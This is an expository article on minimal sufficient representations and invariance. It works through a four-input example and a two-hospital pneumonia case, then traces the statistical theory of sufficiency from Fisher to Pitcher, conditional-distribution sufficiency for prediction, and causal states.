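# Minimal sufficient representations and invariant encoders

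## Sufficient, minimal and invariant representations in one small example

A minimal sufficient representation is the most compressed version of some data that still allows the best possible prediction of a chosen quantity. In statistics, R. A. Fisher introduced sufficiency in the early 1920s as a property of short summaries that can replace a long list of measurements. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea because neural networks also use summaries. A network's encoder turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, and the rest of the network predicts from those numbers alone. Some researchers argue that the smallest summary good enough for prediction should also work best in new conditions, since it has no room for accidental patterns. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "smallest" and "good enough" mean, and we can define both with an example that has four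 inputs.

### Four inputs and their partitions

An input X takes one of four values, a, b, c or d, each with probability 1/4. The target Y, the quantity to predict, is 0 or 1. If X is a or b, Y equals 1 with probability 0.9. If X is c or d, that probability is 0.2.

A *representation* Z is a variable computed from X. If the computation follows a fixed rule, Z alone cannot distinguish inputs that produce the same value, so the representation amounts to a *partition* of the inputs into non-overlapping blocks. A rule that outputs "left" for a and b and "right" for c and d gives the partition {a,b},{c,d}, and so does a rule that outputs 7 and 12 instead. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) also allows random noise in the computation, as long as Z gets all its information about Y through X.

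Z is *sufficient* for Y if X adds nothing to the prediction of Y once Z is known. Formally, Y is *conditionally independent* of X given Z, written Y ⊥ X | Z. The partition {a,b},{c,d} is sufficient. Given only that the input lies in {a,b}, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 after we learn that the input is a. The partition {a,c},{b,d} is not sufficient. Given only that the input lies in {a,c}, the probability is 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2, and it changes to 0.9 if we learn that the input is a or to 0.2 if we learn that it is c.

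Four letters have fifteen partitions, four of which are sufficient: {a,b},{c,d} and the three that split its blocks further. Each of the other eleven puts a or b in the same block as c or d, and so combines two different probabilities into one.

### Counting in bits

The *entropy* of a variable Z is the average uncertainty about its value, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of the value z. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. The partition {a,b},{c,d} has two equally likely blocks, so its entropy is 1 bit. The partition {a},{b},{c,d} has an entropy of ¼·2 + ¼·2 + ½·1 = 1.5 bits, and the full input has 2 bits.

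The *mutual information* I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X. Over all four inputs, Y equals 1 with probability 0.55, so H(Y) ≈ 0.993 bits. Knowing X leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty when X is a or b and 0.722 bits when it is c or d. The average is H(Y|X) ≈ 0.595 bits, so I(X;Y) ≈ 0.397 bits.

The *data-processing inequality* states that if a representation Z comes from X alone, it cannot contain more information about the target Y than X does, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The two sides are equal exactly when Z is sufficient, so we can check sufficiency by calculating both.

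| Partition | Bits about X | Bits about Y | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a},{b},{c},{d} | 2 | 0.397 | yes |
| {a},{b},{c,d} | 1.5 | 0.397 | yes |
| {a,b},{c,d} | 1 | 0.397 | yes |
| {a,c},{b},{d} | 1.5 | 0.199 | no |
| {a},{b,c,d} | 0.811 | 0.135 | no |
| {a,c},{b,d} | 1 | 0 | no |
| {a,b,c,d} | 0 | 0 | no |

In this example, the amount of information a representation carries about X is a poor guide to how useful it is for predicting Y. The partition {a,c},{b},{d} carries half a bit more information about X than {a,b},{c,d} does, but half as much about Y. The partition {a,c},{b,d} carries the same amount about X as {a,b},{c,d}, but no information about Y.

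### Coarser and finer

Identifying the smallest sufficient representation requires comparing representations by content. Z *is a function of* W if one can compute Z from W alone. Balakrishnan (2019), in *Intermediate Statistics*, states this condition as a requirement that any two inputs with the same value of W also have the same value of Z. Every block of W's partition then lies inside a block of Z's, so W is the finer partition and Z the coarser. For example, merging a with b turns {a},{b},{c,d} into {a,b},{c,d}, and no function of the second partition can separate a from b again. Some pairs of partitions cannot be ordered this way. Neither {a,b},{c,d} nor {a,c},{b,d} is a function of the other, though each has an entropy of 1 bit.

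Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction*, trace this ordering to a little-known 1953 article by Claude Shannon. Entropy measures how much information a variable has. Shannon wanted to define the information itself, so he treated two variables as the same information when each is a function of the other.

A representation is *minimal sufficient* if it is sufficient and is a function of every other sufficient representation. The partition {a,b},{c,d} is minimal sufficient because we can get it from each of the other three sufficient partitions by merging blocks. The partition {a},{b},{c,d} is sufficient but not minimal, since it separates a from b and so can't be computed from {a,b},{c,d}.

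There is therefore only one such partition. By definition, two minimal sufficient representations are functions of each other, so each block of either partition lies inside a block of the other. Take a block B of one partition. It lies inside a block C of the other, which lies inside a block B′ of the first. Blocks of one partition never overlap, so B and B′ are the same block, and C must equal it too. The two partitions therefore have the same blocks, and only the labels can differ. Delsol and colleagues prove the matching fact for random variables with finitely many values, showing that variables that are functions of each other differ by a one-to-one relabelling, apart from values of probability zero. The same result holds for general inputs, but the proof needs more care.

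We can merge a and b because they give Y the same probabilities. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) states the general rule that the optimal encoder depends on an input only through the distribution of Y given that input. Its output therefore stays the same under any change to the input that preserves this distribution, such as swapping a for b.

Achille and Soatto instead call a sufficient representation minimal when I(X;Z) is as small as sufficiency allows. The two definitions agree on partitions, since merging blocks always lowers the entropy, but they can disagree when a representation includes noise. Attaching a fair coin toss to the label of {a,b},{c,d} gives a representation that still carries 1 bit about X, so it is minimal in bits. But the toss can't be computed from the label, so this representation is not a function of every other sufficient representation.

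### Two hospitals

So far all the data have come from one source. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) uses the example of predicting pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at several hospitals. Each hospital is an *environment*, a condition of data collection whose distribution may differ from the others. An image contains traces of both the disease and how the hospital takes X-rays. The *pooled* distribution is the distribution of images from all hospitals combined, ignoring where each one came from.

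The four letters can stand for four kinds of image. Let a be a lung with a shadow and a metal mark in the corner of the picture, b a shadow without the mark, c a clear lung with the mark and d a clear lung without it. Suppose that hospital 1 puts the mark on scans from its wards, where patients are sicker, and hospital 2 puts it on scans from a walk-in clinic. All four kinds are equally common at both. With invented figures, the probabilities of pneumonia are:

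| | a (shadow, mark) | b (shadow) | c (clear, mark) | d (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Pooled in equal parts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bottom row is the earlier example. The mark is a *spurious feature*, a part of the input whose relation to the target changes between environments. At hospital 1, the probability of pneumonia is 0.625 with the mark and 0.475 without it, and at hospital 2 these probabilities are swapped.

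In the pooled data both figures are 0.55, so the mark is also a *nuisance* there, meaning a variable that affects the input but is independent of the target. Achille and Soatto give shifts and rotations of an image as typical nuisances, and they call a representation invariant to a nuisance if the two are independent. The partition {a,b},{c,d} carries no information about the mark, while the partition {a},{b},{c,d} carries half a bit and the full input carries one bit. In the last two cases, this equals the extra information about the input that the representation carries compared with the minimal one.

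Invariance across environments is a different condition. Here the environment, E, is the hospital. A representation is *invariant* if Y ⊥ E | Z, meaning that once Z is known, the hospital gives no further information about the diagnosis. From here on, "invariant" has this sense unless qualified. The partition {a,b},{c,d} is invariant because the probability of a positive diagnosis is 0.9 for a shadow and 0.2 for a clear lung at both hospitals. The partition {a},{b},{c,d} is not, because the probability for an image of type a is 0.95 at one hospital and 0.85 at the other.

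Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that relabelling a representation one-to-one cannot change whether it is invariant, and that a constant representation, the single block {a,b,c,d}, is invariant exactly when the overall distribution of Y is the same in every environment. That is the case here, at 0.55, so a representation that ignores the image is invariant. Invariance is useful only with some guarantee about prediction, and sufficiency is the natural candidate.

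### The claim, and which distribution it is about

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how brains might encode probabilities, states without qualification that a code both minimal and sufficient is necessarily invariant to all nuisance variation. Achille and Soatto state the stronger claim of an equivalence, under conditions on how noisy the target is. A more ambitious version replaces nuisances with environments and claims that the smallest sufficient encoder keeps only what is stable about the relation between input and target. If that were true in general, it would offer a simple route to *out-of-distribution generalisation*, accurate prediction in environments that differ from those used in training. One could pool the data and compress it as far as prediction allows, without recording which hospital an image came from.

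The example of the two invented hospitals supports the claim. The minimal sufficient partition of the pooled data, {a,b},{c,d}, is invariant, and none of the larger sufficient partitions are.

But the result depends on the mixture. If hospital 1 supplies three quarters of the images, the pooled probabilities become 0.925, 0.875, 0.25 and 0.15. These are all different, so the only sufficient partition is the one that keeps all four inputs apart. The smallest sufficient encoder now retains the mark and is not invariant. The partition {a,b},{c,d} is still invariant, because invariance compares the distributions at the two hospitals and neither has changed. It is no longer sufficient, because sufficiency depends on the pooled distribution. The loss is small, since the input now carries 0.406 bits about Y and the shadow alone carries 0.397.

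Real hospitals differ by more than this. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network identified the source of more than 99.9 percent of the test images from these two, in part from a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

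The team measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, where guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled data from the two systems. A network trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues resampled the data to test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible. With pneumonia at 5 percent in both training hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on them and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the other, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough, but the score there fell in all four unbalanced versions they tried. In an unbalanced pool, the hospital predicts the disease,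 so it is not a nuisance variable. A representation sufficient for the pool has to keep traces of the hospital, even when compressed to the minimum. The problem persists in recent work and extends beyond differences between hospitals. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) found that chest X-ray models still scored above chance with the clinically relevant parts of the image masked out.

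The definition of invariance also has a gap when the image identifies its hospital. The hospital's name then adds no information about Y beyond what the image contains, so taking the complete image as Z satisfies Y ⊥ E | Z for those two hospitals, even though it is of no special help at a third. Patel therefore treats invariance as meaningful only for inputs that can occur in every environment.

An invariant representation may also not exist. Scans from Mount Sinai were labeled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two systems used. Slavutsky and Blei point out that when diagnostic criteria differ between hospitals, no representation of the image can in general make the diagnosis independent of the hospital. They aim instead for a *robust* representation, which supports the lowest achievable prediction risk averaged over environments.

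## The minimal sufficient statistic in statistics, 1922 to 1972

Statisticians developed the theory of minimal sufficiency for an unknown parameter rather than a prediction target. A *parameter* is a fixed number that determines the distribution of the data, such as the probability θ that a coin lands heads. A *statistic* is any function of the sample, so it corresponds to a representation without added noise.

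### Fisher's definition and the factorisation criterion

Fisher apparently first noticed sufficiency in 1920, while comparing two measures of the accuracy of an observation, according to the bibliography in *Sufficient Statistics*. He named it in 1922. By his definition, which the lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) quote, a statistic is sufficient if nothing else calculated from the sample would add information about the parameter.

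In modern terms, a statistic T is sufficient if the conditional distribution of the sample, given the value of T, is the same for every value of the parameter θ. Someone who has lost the sample but still knows T can generate a substitute without knowing θ, by drawing at random from that conditional distribution. The substitute has the same distribution as the original sample, so any method of estimation performs as well on the substitute, on average, as on the original.

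Jerzy Neyman gave an easier test in 1935, and later authors extended it. Write f(x; θ) for the probability of the sample x, or for its density if the data are continuous. As a function of θ, this is the *likelihood*. The *factorisation criterion* states that T is sufficient exactly when

f(x; θ) = g(T(x); θ) · h(x)

for some nonnegative functions g and h. The parameter then enters only through T.

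The proof is short when the sample has countably many possible values. If the likelihood factorises, the probability of x given T = t is h(x) divided by the sum of h over all samples with T = t, because g(t; θ) cancels. Conversely, if T is sufficient, we can let g be the probability of the value T(x) and h the probability of x given that value.

### Three ways to summarise n coin tosses

If a coin with unknown probability θ of heads is tossed n times independently, a particular sequence with t heads has probability θᵗ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ. This depends on the sequence only through t, so the total number of heads is sufficient, with h = 1. The pair (first toss, total) and the full sequence are also sufficient, because each contains the total and so the same factorisation applies.

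| Statistic | Possible values, n tosses | Possible values, 10 tosses | Probability of one sequence, given the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1 |
| First toss and total | 2n | 20 | 1/84 |
| Total | n + 1 | 11 | 1/210 |

The last column is for a sequence of ten tosses that starts with heads and has four heads in all. None of its entries depends on θ, as sufficiency requires.

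With two or more tosses, we cannot compute the pair from the total, because heads-tails and tails-heads have the same total but different first tosses. So neither the pair nor the full sequence is minimal.

To show that the total is minimal, we have to show that it is a function of every sufficient statistic. Suppose that S is sufficient and takes the same value on two sequences x and y, which have t and u heads. By the factorisation criterion, f(y; θ)/f(x; θ) = h(y)/h(x), which does not depend on θ. For coin tosses this ratio is (θ/(1 − θ)) raised to the power u − t, which is constant in θ only if u = t. Any two sequences with the same value of S therefore have the same total, so the total is a function of S.

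Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé made this property a definition in 1950. A year later Eugene Dynkin called a statistic "necessary" if it is a function of every sufficient statistic, so the total would be both necessary and sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Statistics* notes that his term never became popular.

### The likelihood-ratio partition

The coin argument works for any model with countably many possible samples. Among samples that have positive probability for some θ, x and y are in the same block if f(y; θ) = c · f(x; θ) for every θ, where c is a positive constant that may depend on x and y but not on θ.

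This partition is sufficient. To show this, the lecture notes *Sufficient Principle, Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (2020) choose one sample from each block to represent it. The likelihood of any sample x is then the likelihood of its representative times a factor that does not depend on the parameter, which is the factorisation that sufficiency requires.

Every sufficient statistic S also determines the partition. If S(x) = S(y) = s, then f(x; θ) = g(s; θ)h(x) and f(y; θ) = g(s; θ)h(y). Both h(x) and h(y) are positive, since otherwise one of the samples would have probability zero for every θ. Hence f(y; θ) = (h(y)/h(x)) · f(x; θ), so x and y are in the same block. We can therefore compute the block from S, which makes the likelihood-ratio partition minimal sufficient.

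The likelihoods within a block must be proportional but need not be equal. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) gives an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are θ/3, 2θ/3, (1 − θ)/3 and 2(1 − θ)/3. For every θ, the second outcome is twice as likely as the first and the fourth is twice as likely as the third, so the minimal partition is {1,2},{3,4}. A criterion that Johann Pfanzagl published in 1994 compares the factors g without first removing such constants, so it would wrongly accept as minimal the partition that keeps all four outcomes apart.

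How far we can compress a sample depends on the model. For n measurements from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean, the sum is minimal sufficient, so one number is enough. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. If θ is its unknown centre, the reciprocal of the likelihood is a polynomial in θ with complex roots xⱼ ± i, one pair for each measurement xⱼ. Two samples have proportional likelihoods only if these roots agree. The samples must then contain the same numbers, so we can discard only the order of the measurements.

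### What "unique" means

With continuous data, changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability, so one distribution has many equally valid densities. The likelihood-ratio partition compares densities point by point, so it can depend on which of these densities we choose.

Cavalcante and Patriota use this to refute a rule in several textbooks, including Schervish (1995) and Wasserman (2004), that applies the likelihood-ratio test to any densities. Their counterexample uses at least two normal measurements with unknown mean θ. It assigns a possible sample to each θ so that every sample belongs to some θ, then sets the density for θ to zero at its assigned sample. Each density changes at only one point. But for any two different samples x and y, there is now a θ whose density is zero at y and positive at x, so no two samples have proportional likelihoods. By the textbook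 rule, the full sample would be minimal sufficient, but it is not, because the sum is sufficient and we cannot recover the full sample from it.

They fix the problem by comparing likelihoods over a countable set of parameter values, such as the rational numbers. A countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero, but an uncountable union can cover every possible sample, as it did here. For samples in Euclidean space and many more general spaces, they prove that a sufficient statistic T is minimal if T(x) = T(y) whenever x and y have proportional likelihoods over some fixed countable set of parameter values.

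A minimal sufficient statistic is unique only up to one-to-one recoding and changes on a *null event*, which is an event that has probability zero for every θ. For the normal sample, we can double the sum, or replace it with 0 at one particular sample, and the result is still minimal sufficient.

We can also state uniqueness without mentioning recodings. The *σ-algebra generated by* T is the collection of events we can decide from the value of T, such as "the total is even". If we add all the null events to this collection, every minimal sufficient statistic gives the same σ-algebra. The lecture notes *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003) point out that, oddly, this unique σ-algebra is the largest of the minimal sufficient ones as a collection of sets, because the others may leave out null events.

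### When a minimal sufficient statistic exists

When a sample can take only countably many values, the likelihood-ratio partition shows that a minimal sufficient statistic exists. For general samples, the standard condition for existence is domination. A family of distributions is *dominated* if all of them have densities relative to a single σ-finite measure, such as length or volume. (A measure is σ-finite if countably many pieces of finite measure cover the space.) The normal distributions are dominated by length. The distributions concentrated at single points of a line are not dominated, since the measure would need to give positive weight to uncountably many points, which a σ-finite measure cannot do.

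Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage showed in 1949 that every dominated family of distributions has a countable subfamily with the same null events. Let ν be a weighted average of the distributions in that subfamily, with positive weights. A statistic is sufficient exactly when it determines the density of every distribution in the family relative to ν, apart from null events. This criterion implies Raghu Raj Bahadur's 1954 theorem that every dominated family has a minimal sufficient σ-algebra. The σ-algebra generated by all these densities is sufficient, and it is minimal because every sufficient statistic determines each density.

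The result can fail if ν does not come from the family. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Minimal sufficient statistic* states it for densities relative to any dominating measure, but the example with four outcomes shows that this is too broad. Relative to counting measure, the densities are the four probabilities, which separate all four outcomes. Relative to the distribution with θ = 1/2, they are 2θ for the first two outcomes and 2(1 − θ) for the last two, which gives the minimal partition.

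If a family is not dominated, we could try keeping only the events that belong to every sufficient σ-algebra. *On the Existence of a Minimal Sufficient Subfield* (Hasegawa and Perlman, 1973) builds on Donald Burkholder's 1961 proof that the events common to countably many sufficient σ-algebras form a sufficient σ-algebra, provided each one contains the null events. This can fail for uncountably many σ-algebras. Tom Pitcher showed in 1957 that a minimal sufficient σ-algebra need not exist.

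An example shows what can go wrong. The observation is a nonzero real number, and the events are the *Borel sets*, which we get from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Choose a set E of positive numbers that is not a Borel set. For each θ in E, the family contains the distribution that gives θ and −θ probability 1/2 each. For every other positive θ, it contains two distributions, one concentrated at θ and the other at −θ.

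For any one θ in E, a statistic that merges θ with −θ and keeps all other values distinct is sufficient, because only one distribution produces either value, and under that distribution the two are equally likely. A minimal sufficient statistic would be a function of every such statistic, so it would have to merge θ with −θ for every θ in E.

Sufficiency requires a single rule, valid for the whole family, that gives the probability that the observation is positive given this statistic. The rule has to give 1/2 when the absolute value of the observation is in E, and 0 or 1 otherwise. The positive observations for which it gives 1/2 would then form a Borel set, but they are exactly the set E, which is not Borel. Each merge preserves sufficiency on its own, but making all of them would require E to be Borel, so there is no minimal sufficient statistic.

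The same set E shows that extra information can destroy sufficiency. If the family contains the two-point distribution for every positive θ, the absolute value is sufficient. Suppose we also reveal the sign, but only when the absolute value is in E. The probability of a positive observation is then 1/2 exactly when the absolute value lies outside E, and again no Borel function gives this probability. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* opens by remarking that any σ-algebra larger than a sufficient one is also sufficient, which is guaranteed only for dominated families.

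Hasegawa and Perlman prove that a minimal sufficient σ-algebra exists under *coherence*, a weaker condition than domination. Suppose each distribution in the family is assigned a function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose also that for any countable set of these distributions, a single function equals each one's assigned function, except on an event of probability zero under that distribution. The family is coherent if, whenever this holds, a single function does the same for all the distributions. The example with E is not coherent, because a suitable function exists for every countable set of distributions but not for the whole family. Hasegawa and Perlman also show that coherence is not necessary, by giving a family that lacks it but still has a minimal sufficient σ-algebra.

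They also found an error in a construction from Pitcher's *A more general property than domination for sets of probability measures* (1965). Pitcher generated a σ-algebra from the density of each distribution relative to the sum of that distribution and another. For the uniform distributions on [0,1], [1,2] and [2,3], the densities that compare the first two can have any values on the third interval, since both distributions give it probability zero. Some choices of these values separate all the points there, so the resulting σ-algebra is not minimal. This is much the same oversight about null sets as in the textbook rule.

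A σ-algebra can also separate the same points as a statistic without containing the same events. *Sufficiency and Estimation* considers the σ-algebra of subsets of [0,1] that are countable or have a countable complement. These sets separate every pair of points, as the full observation does, but the interval from 0 to 1/2 is not among them. The σ-algebra is sufficient for any two discrete distributions on [0,1], but not for the family of all such distributions. In 1972 Dieter Landers and Lothar Rogge published two counterexamples to the assumption that minimal sufficient statistics and minimal sufficient σ-algebras always correspond.

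None of these failures can occur with data stored in a fixed amount of computer memory, which have only finitely many possible values.

### Maximal invariants

Symmetry gives another way to reduce data. Suppose a group of transformations, such as all reorderings of n measurements, acts on the samples. The *orbit* of a sample is the set of samples the transformations can turn it into. A function is invariant under the group if it is constant on each orbit, and it is a *maximal invariant* if it also takes different values on different orbits. Every invariant function is a function of a maximal invariant.

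A maximal invariant is the finest summary that respects the symmetry, whereas a minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest summary that preserves the information about the parameter. A maximal invariant can contain none of that information. For normal measurements with an unknown mean, the sum is a minimal sufficient statistic and contains all the information about the mean. Under the group that adds the same number to every measurement, the differences between measurements are a maximal invariant. Their distribution is the same whatever the mean is, so they contain no information about it.

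Reordering is a safer symmetry, because it does not change the distribution of independent measurements. In *Generative Distribution Embeddings*, Fishman, Gowri and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, for m independent draws from a completely unknown distribution P, the maximal invariant for reordering is also minimal sufficient. This invariant is the *empirical measure*, which gives weight 1/m to each draw, so it records which values occurred and how often, but not in what order.

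Two samples of size m with the same empirical measure are reorderings of each other, so the empirical measure is a maximal invariant. It is sufficient because all m! orderings of the draws are equally likely, whatever P is. It is minimal because the family is large enough that every sufficient statistic must distinguish samples with different empirical measures. By the earlier argument about likelihood ratios, a sufficient statistic can take the same value on samples x and y only if the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on P. If x and y have different empirical measures, we can change this ratio by changing the weights of a distribution concentrated on their values.

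Fishman and colleagues only sketch the proof, and their last step assumes that a function which is constant wherever the statistic is constant must be measurable from it. The example of countable sets and their complements shows that this is not always true. We can fill the gap as follows. For any bounded function r that ignores order, sufficiency means that one rule gives the expected value of r given the statistic under every P. When P is concentrated on finitely many values, that expected value is r itself. Every sample has positive probability under some such P, so the rule gives r for every sample.

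For a smaller family, the two reductions may differ. If we know that the draws are normal with variance 1, the sum is minimal sufficient, and the empirical measure contains unnecessary detail. Choosing a different group can sometimes make the two reductions agree again. Cavalcante and Patriota prove that the sorted absolute values are minimal sufficient for the family of all densities symmetric around zero. These values are also a maximal invariant for the group that reorders the draws and changes their signs.

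Domination also matters when reduction by sufficiency is combined with reduction by invariance. Landers and Rogge, in *On Sufficiency and Invariance* (1973), give conditions under which the events kept by both reductions are sufficient for the invariant part of the problem. Their result holds for dominated families but not, in general, for undominated ones.

### Minimal does not mean free of ancillary information

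A statistic is *ancillary* if its distribution does not depend on θ, as with the differences between normal measurements. Even a minimal sufficient statistic often contains ancillary information.

Suppose a fair die is rolled and a coin with probability θ of heads is tossed as many times as the die shows. A particular sequence of n tosses with t heads has probability (1/6)θᵗ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ. Two sequences have proportional likelihoods exactly when they agree on both n and t, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the pair (n, t). The number of tosses is ancillary because its distribution depends on the die and not on θ. We still need it to judge how strong the evidence is, because three heads in six tosses support a fair coin more strongly than one head in two.

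This also limits the use of the theorem on the empirical measure, which holds for a fixed sample size. Fishman and colleagues use the theorem to design encoders for sets of data, such as all the cells from one patient. To keep a network from using the size of the set, they require that duplicating every item leave the output unchanged, so an encoder can average over the items but not add them up. But one head in two tosses and three heads in six have the same empirical measure, so when sizes vary, such an encoder discards information that a sufficient statistic would keep.

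Lehmann and Scheffé introduced *completeness*, which excludes these cases. A statistic T is complete if every function of T with expected value 0 for every θ equals 0, apart from null events. The pair from the die experiment is not complete, because the number of tosses minus 3.5 has expected value 0 but is never 0. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* proves that every complete sufficient statistic is minimal.

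Debabrata Basu proved in 1955 that a complete sufficient statistic T is independent of every ancillary statistic. Let A be an event that depends only on an ancillary statistic. The probability of A does not depend on θ, and because T is sufficient, the probability of A given T does not depend on θ either. The difference between these two probabilities is a function of T with expected value 0 for every θ. Because T is complete, this difference equals 0, so knowing T does not change the probability of A.

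Minimality alone does not give this independence. If measurements are uniform between θ and θ + 1, the smallest and largest together are minimal sufficient. Their difference, the range, is ancillary, and its expected value for n measurements is (n − 1)/(n + 1) whatever θ is. Yet θ must lie between the largest measurement minus 1 and the smallest measurement, an interval of length 1 minus the range, so a range of 0.9 confines θ to an interval of length 0.1. In the Cauchy model, the sorted sample of n values is minimal sufficient, and the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring values are all ancillary.

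If θ is drawn at random, independently of the die, and used as the prediction target, the die roll is also a nuisance in the machine-learning sense. It sets the number of tosses, which affects the input but is independent of the target. Yet we can read the number of tosses exactly from the minimal sufficient representation. This disproves the unqualified claim in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that a minimal and sufficient code is invariant to all nuisance variation.

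## The minimal representation for predicting a target, from 1989

Replacing the unknown parameter with a random target Y makes the theory simpler. A parameter comes with a family of distributions, and a minimal sufficient statistic can fail to exist only when no single measure dominates that family. Prediction involves one joint distribution of X and Y, so this problem does not arise. The minimal sufficient representation is the conditional distribution of Y given X.

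### Statement and proof

We write s(x) for the distribution P(Y | X = x) and S for the random variable s(X). Each value of S is a probability distribution. When Y is 0 or 1, one number describes this distribution, so in the four-letter example S is 0.9 for a and b and 0.2 for c and d.

The theorem states that S is sufficient for Y, and that S is a function of every sufficient representation, apart from events of probability zero.

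To prove sufficiency, take any set A of target values. Given S alone, the probability that Y is in A is an average over the inputs that have that value of S. Those inputs all give A the same probability, so the average equals that probability. X is one of those inputs, so learning X as well does not change the probability. Hence Y ⊥ X | S.

To prove minimality, let Z be any sufficient representation. Then, with probability one,

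P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z).

Adding Z to X leaves the conditional distribution of Y unchanged because Z comes from X alone, and dropping X once we have Z also leaves it unchanged, by the definition of sufficiency. The left side is S and the right side depends only on Z, so we can compute S from Z by the rule g(z) = P(Y | Z = z).

S is therefore minimal sufficient, and so unique up to relabelling and events of probability zero.

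Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, give this proof for variables with values in *standard Borel spaces*, a class that includes finite sets, Euclidean spaces and spaces of infinite sequences of numbers. In such spaces the conditional distributions P(Y | X = x) always exist. Countably many sets A are also enough to determine a distribution, so the union of the exceptional events, one for each A, still has probability zero.

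### Noise, leaks and the joint distribution

The proof does not require Z to be a fixed function of X. An encoder may add random noise, as long as Y ⊥ Z | X, meaning that Z has no information about Y beyond what X provides. Without this condition the theorem is false. For example, if Z = Y, then Y ⊥ X | Z holds trivially, but we cannot compute S from Z, because Y can equal 1 both when S is 0.9 and when S is 0.2.

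A sufficient encoder can output noise along with S, but its output must still determine S. Attaching a coin toss to the block label, {a,b} or {c,d}, keeps the encoder sufficient, since g can ignore the toss. An encoder that reports the wrong block one time in ten is not sufficient. When it reports {a,b}, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.83, and this probability rises to 0.9 if we learn that the input is a.

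The argument uses the conditional part of the joint distribution, P(Y | X), as the map s, and the distribution of X to determine which inputs have probability zero. Changing the mixture of hospitals changed s because their conditional probabilities differ. If the hospitals had differed only in how often each kind of image occurs, s would be the same for every mixture.

### When the receiver already knows something

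Wang and Dai study communication where a sender observes X and a receiver who already has some side information C wants to predict Y. The minimal representation is then S = P(Y | X, C). They prove that any representation Z with Y ⊥ X | (Z, C), together with C, determines S.

In the evenly pooled hospital data, suppose the receiver already knows whether the lung has a shadow. A constant message is then sufficient, even though S takes two values and so is not a function of the message alone.

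Side information can also make the minimal representation larger. If the receiver instead knows which hospital took the image, the metal mark helps predict pneumonia, though it is useless in the even pool. Within each hospital, the four kinds of image all have different probabilities of pneumonia, so the sender has to distinguish all four.

The same framework measures how much worse prediction becomes when a representation is not sufficient. *Log loss* scores a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Wang and Dai show that replacing X with Z raises the lowest achievable average log loss by exactly I(X;Y | Z, C). Without side information, this equals I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y). For the partition {a,c},{b},{d}, the increase is 0.199 bits, half of the input's information about the target.

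### Causal states

Physicists studying sequences of observations arrived at the same object. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* credits the construction to a 1989 article by James Crutchfield and Karl Young. Two pasts are equivalent if they lead to the same distribution over all futures, and each block of equivalent pasts is a *causal state*. If X is the entire past and Y the entire future, the causal state is S. The word "causal" is a little misleading, since the definition involves only conditional probabilities and no interventions.

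Suppose that in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a 0 always follows a 1, and either symbol is equally likely to follow a 0. Only the last symbol matters for the future, so the infinitely many pasts form two causal states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy of the causal states, called *statistical complexity*, is 0.918 bits here. The past carries 0.252 bits of information about the future. A predictor has to store more than three times that amount, because no smaller memory would predict as well.

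*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) uses a different argument from the one above to prove that causal states are minimal. Suppose some partition of the pasts predicts the future as well as the full past does. If one of its blocks contained parts of two causal states, the forecast for that block would be a mixture of two different distributions. The entropy of such a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts, so the forecast would be worse. Each block must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts of probability zero.

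Uniqueness then follows from an identity. Let R be a partition that predicts equally well. For any two variables with finite entropy,

H(S) − H(S | R) = H(R) − H(R | S).

Since S is a function of R, H(S | R) = 0. If R has the same entropy as S, then H(R | S) = 0, so R is a function of S and the two partitions agree.

This argument relies on S having finite entropy. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the set of causal states may be finite, fractal or continuous. If P(Y = 1 | X) varies continuously with the input, every sufficient partition has infinite entropy, so choosing the smallest entropy no longer identifies a single partition, although the definition by functions still does. This affects *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2022), which defines the minimal sufficient statistic as the sufficient function of X with the smallest entropy and states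 that it is unique up to isomorphism (a one-to-one relabelling).

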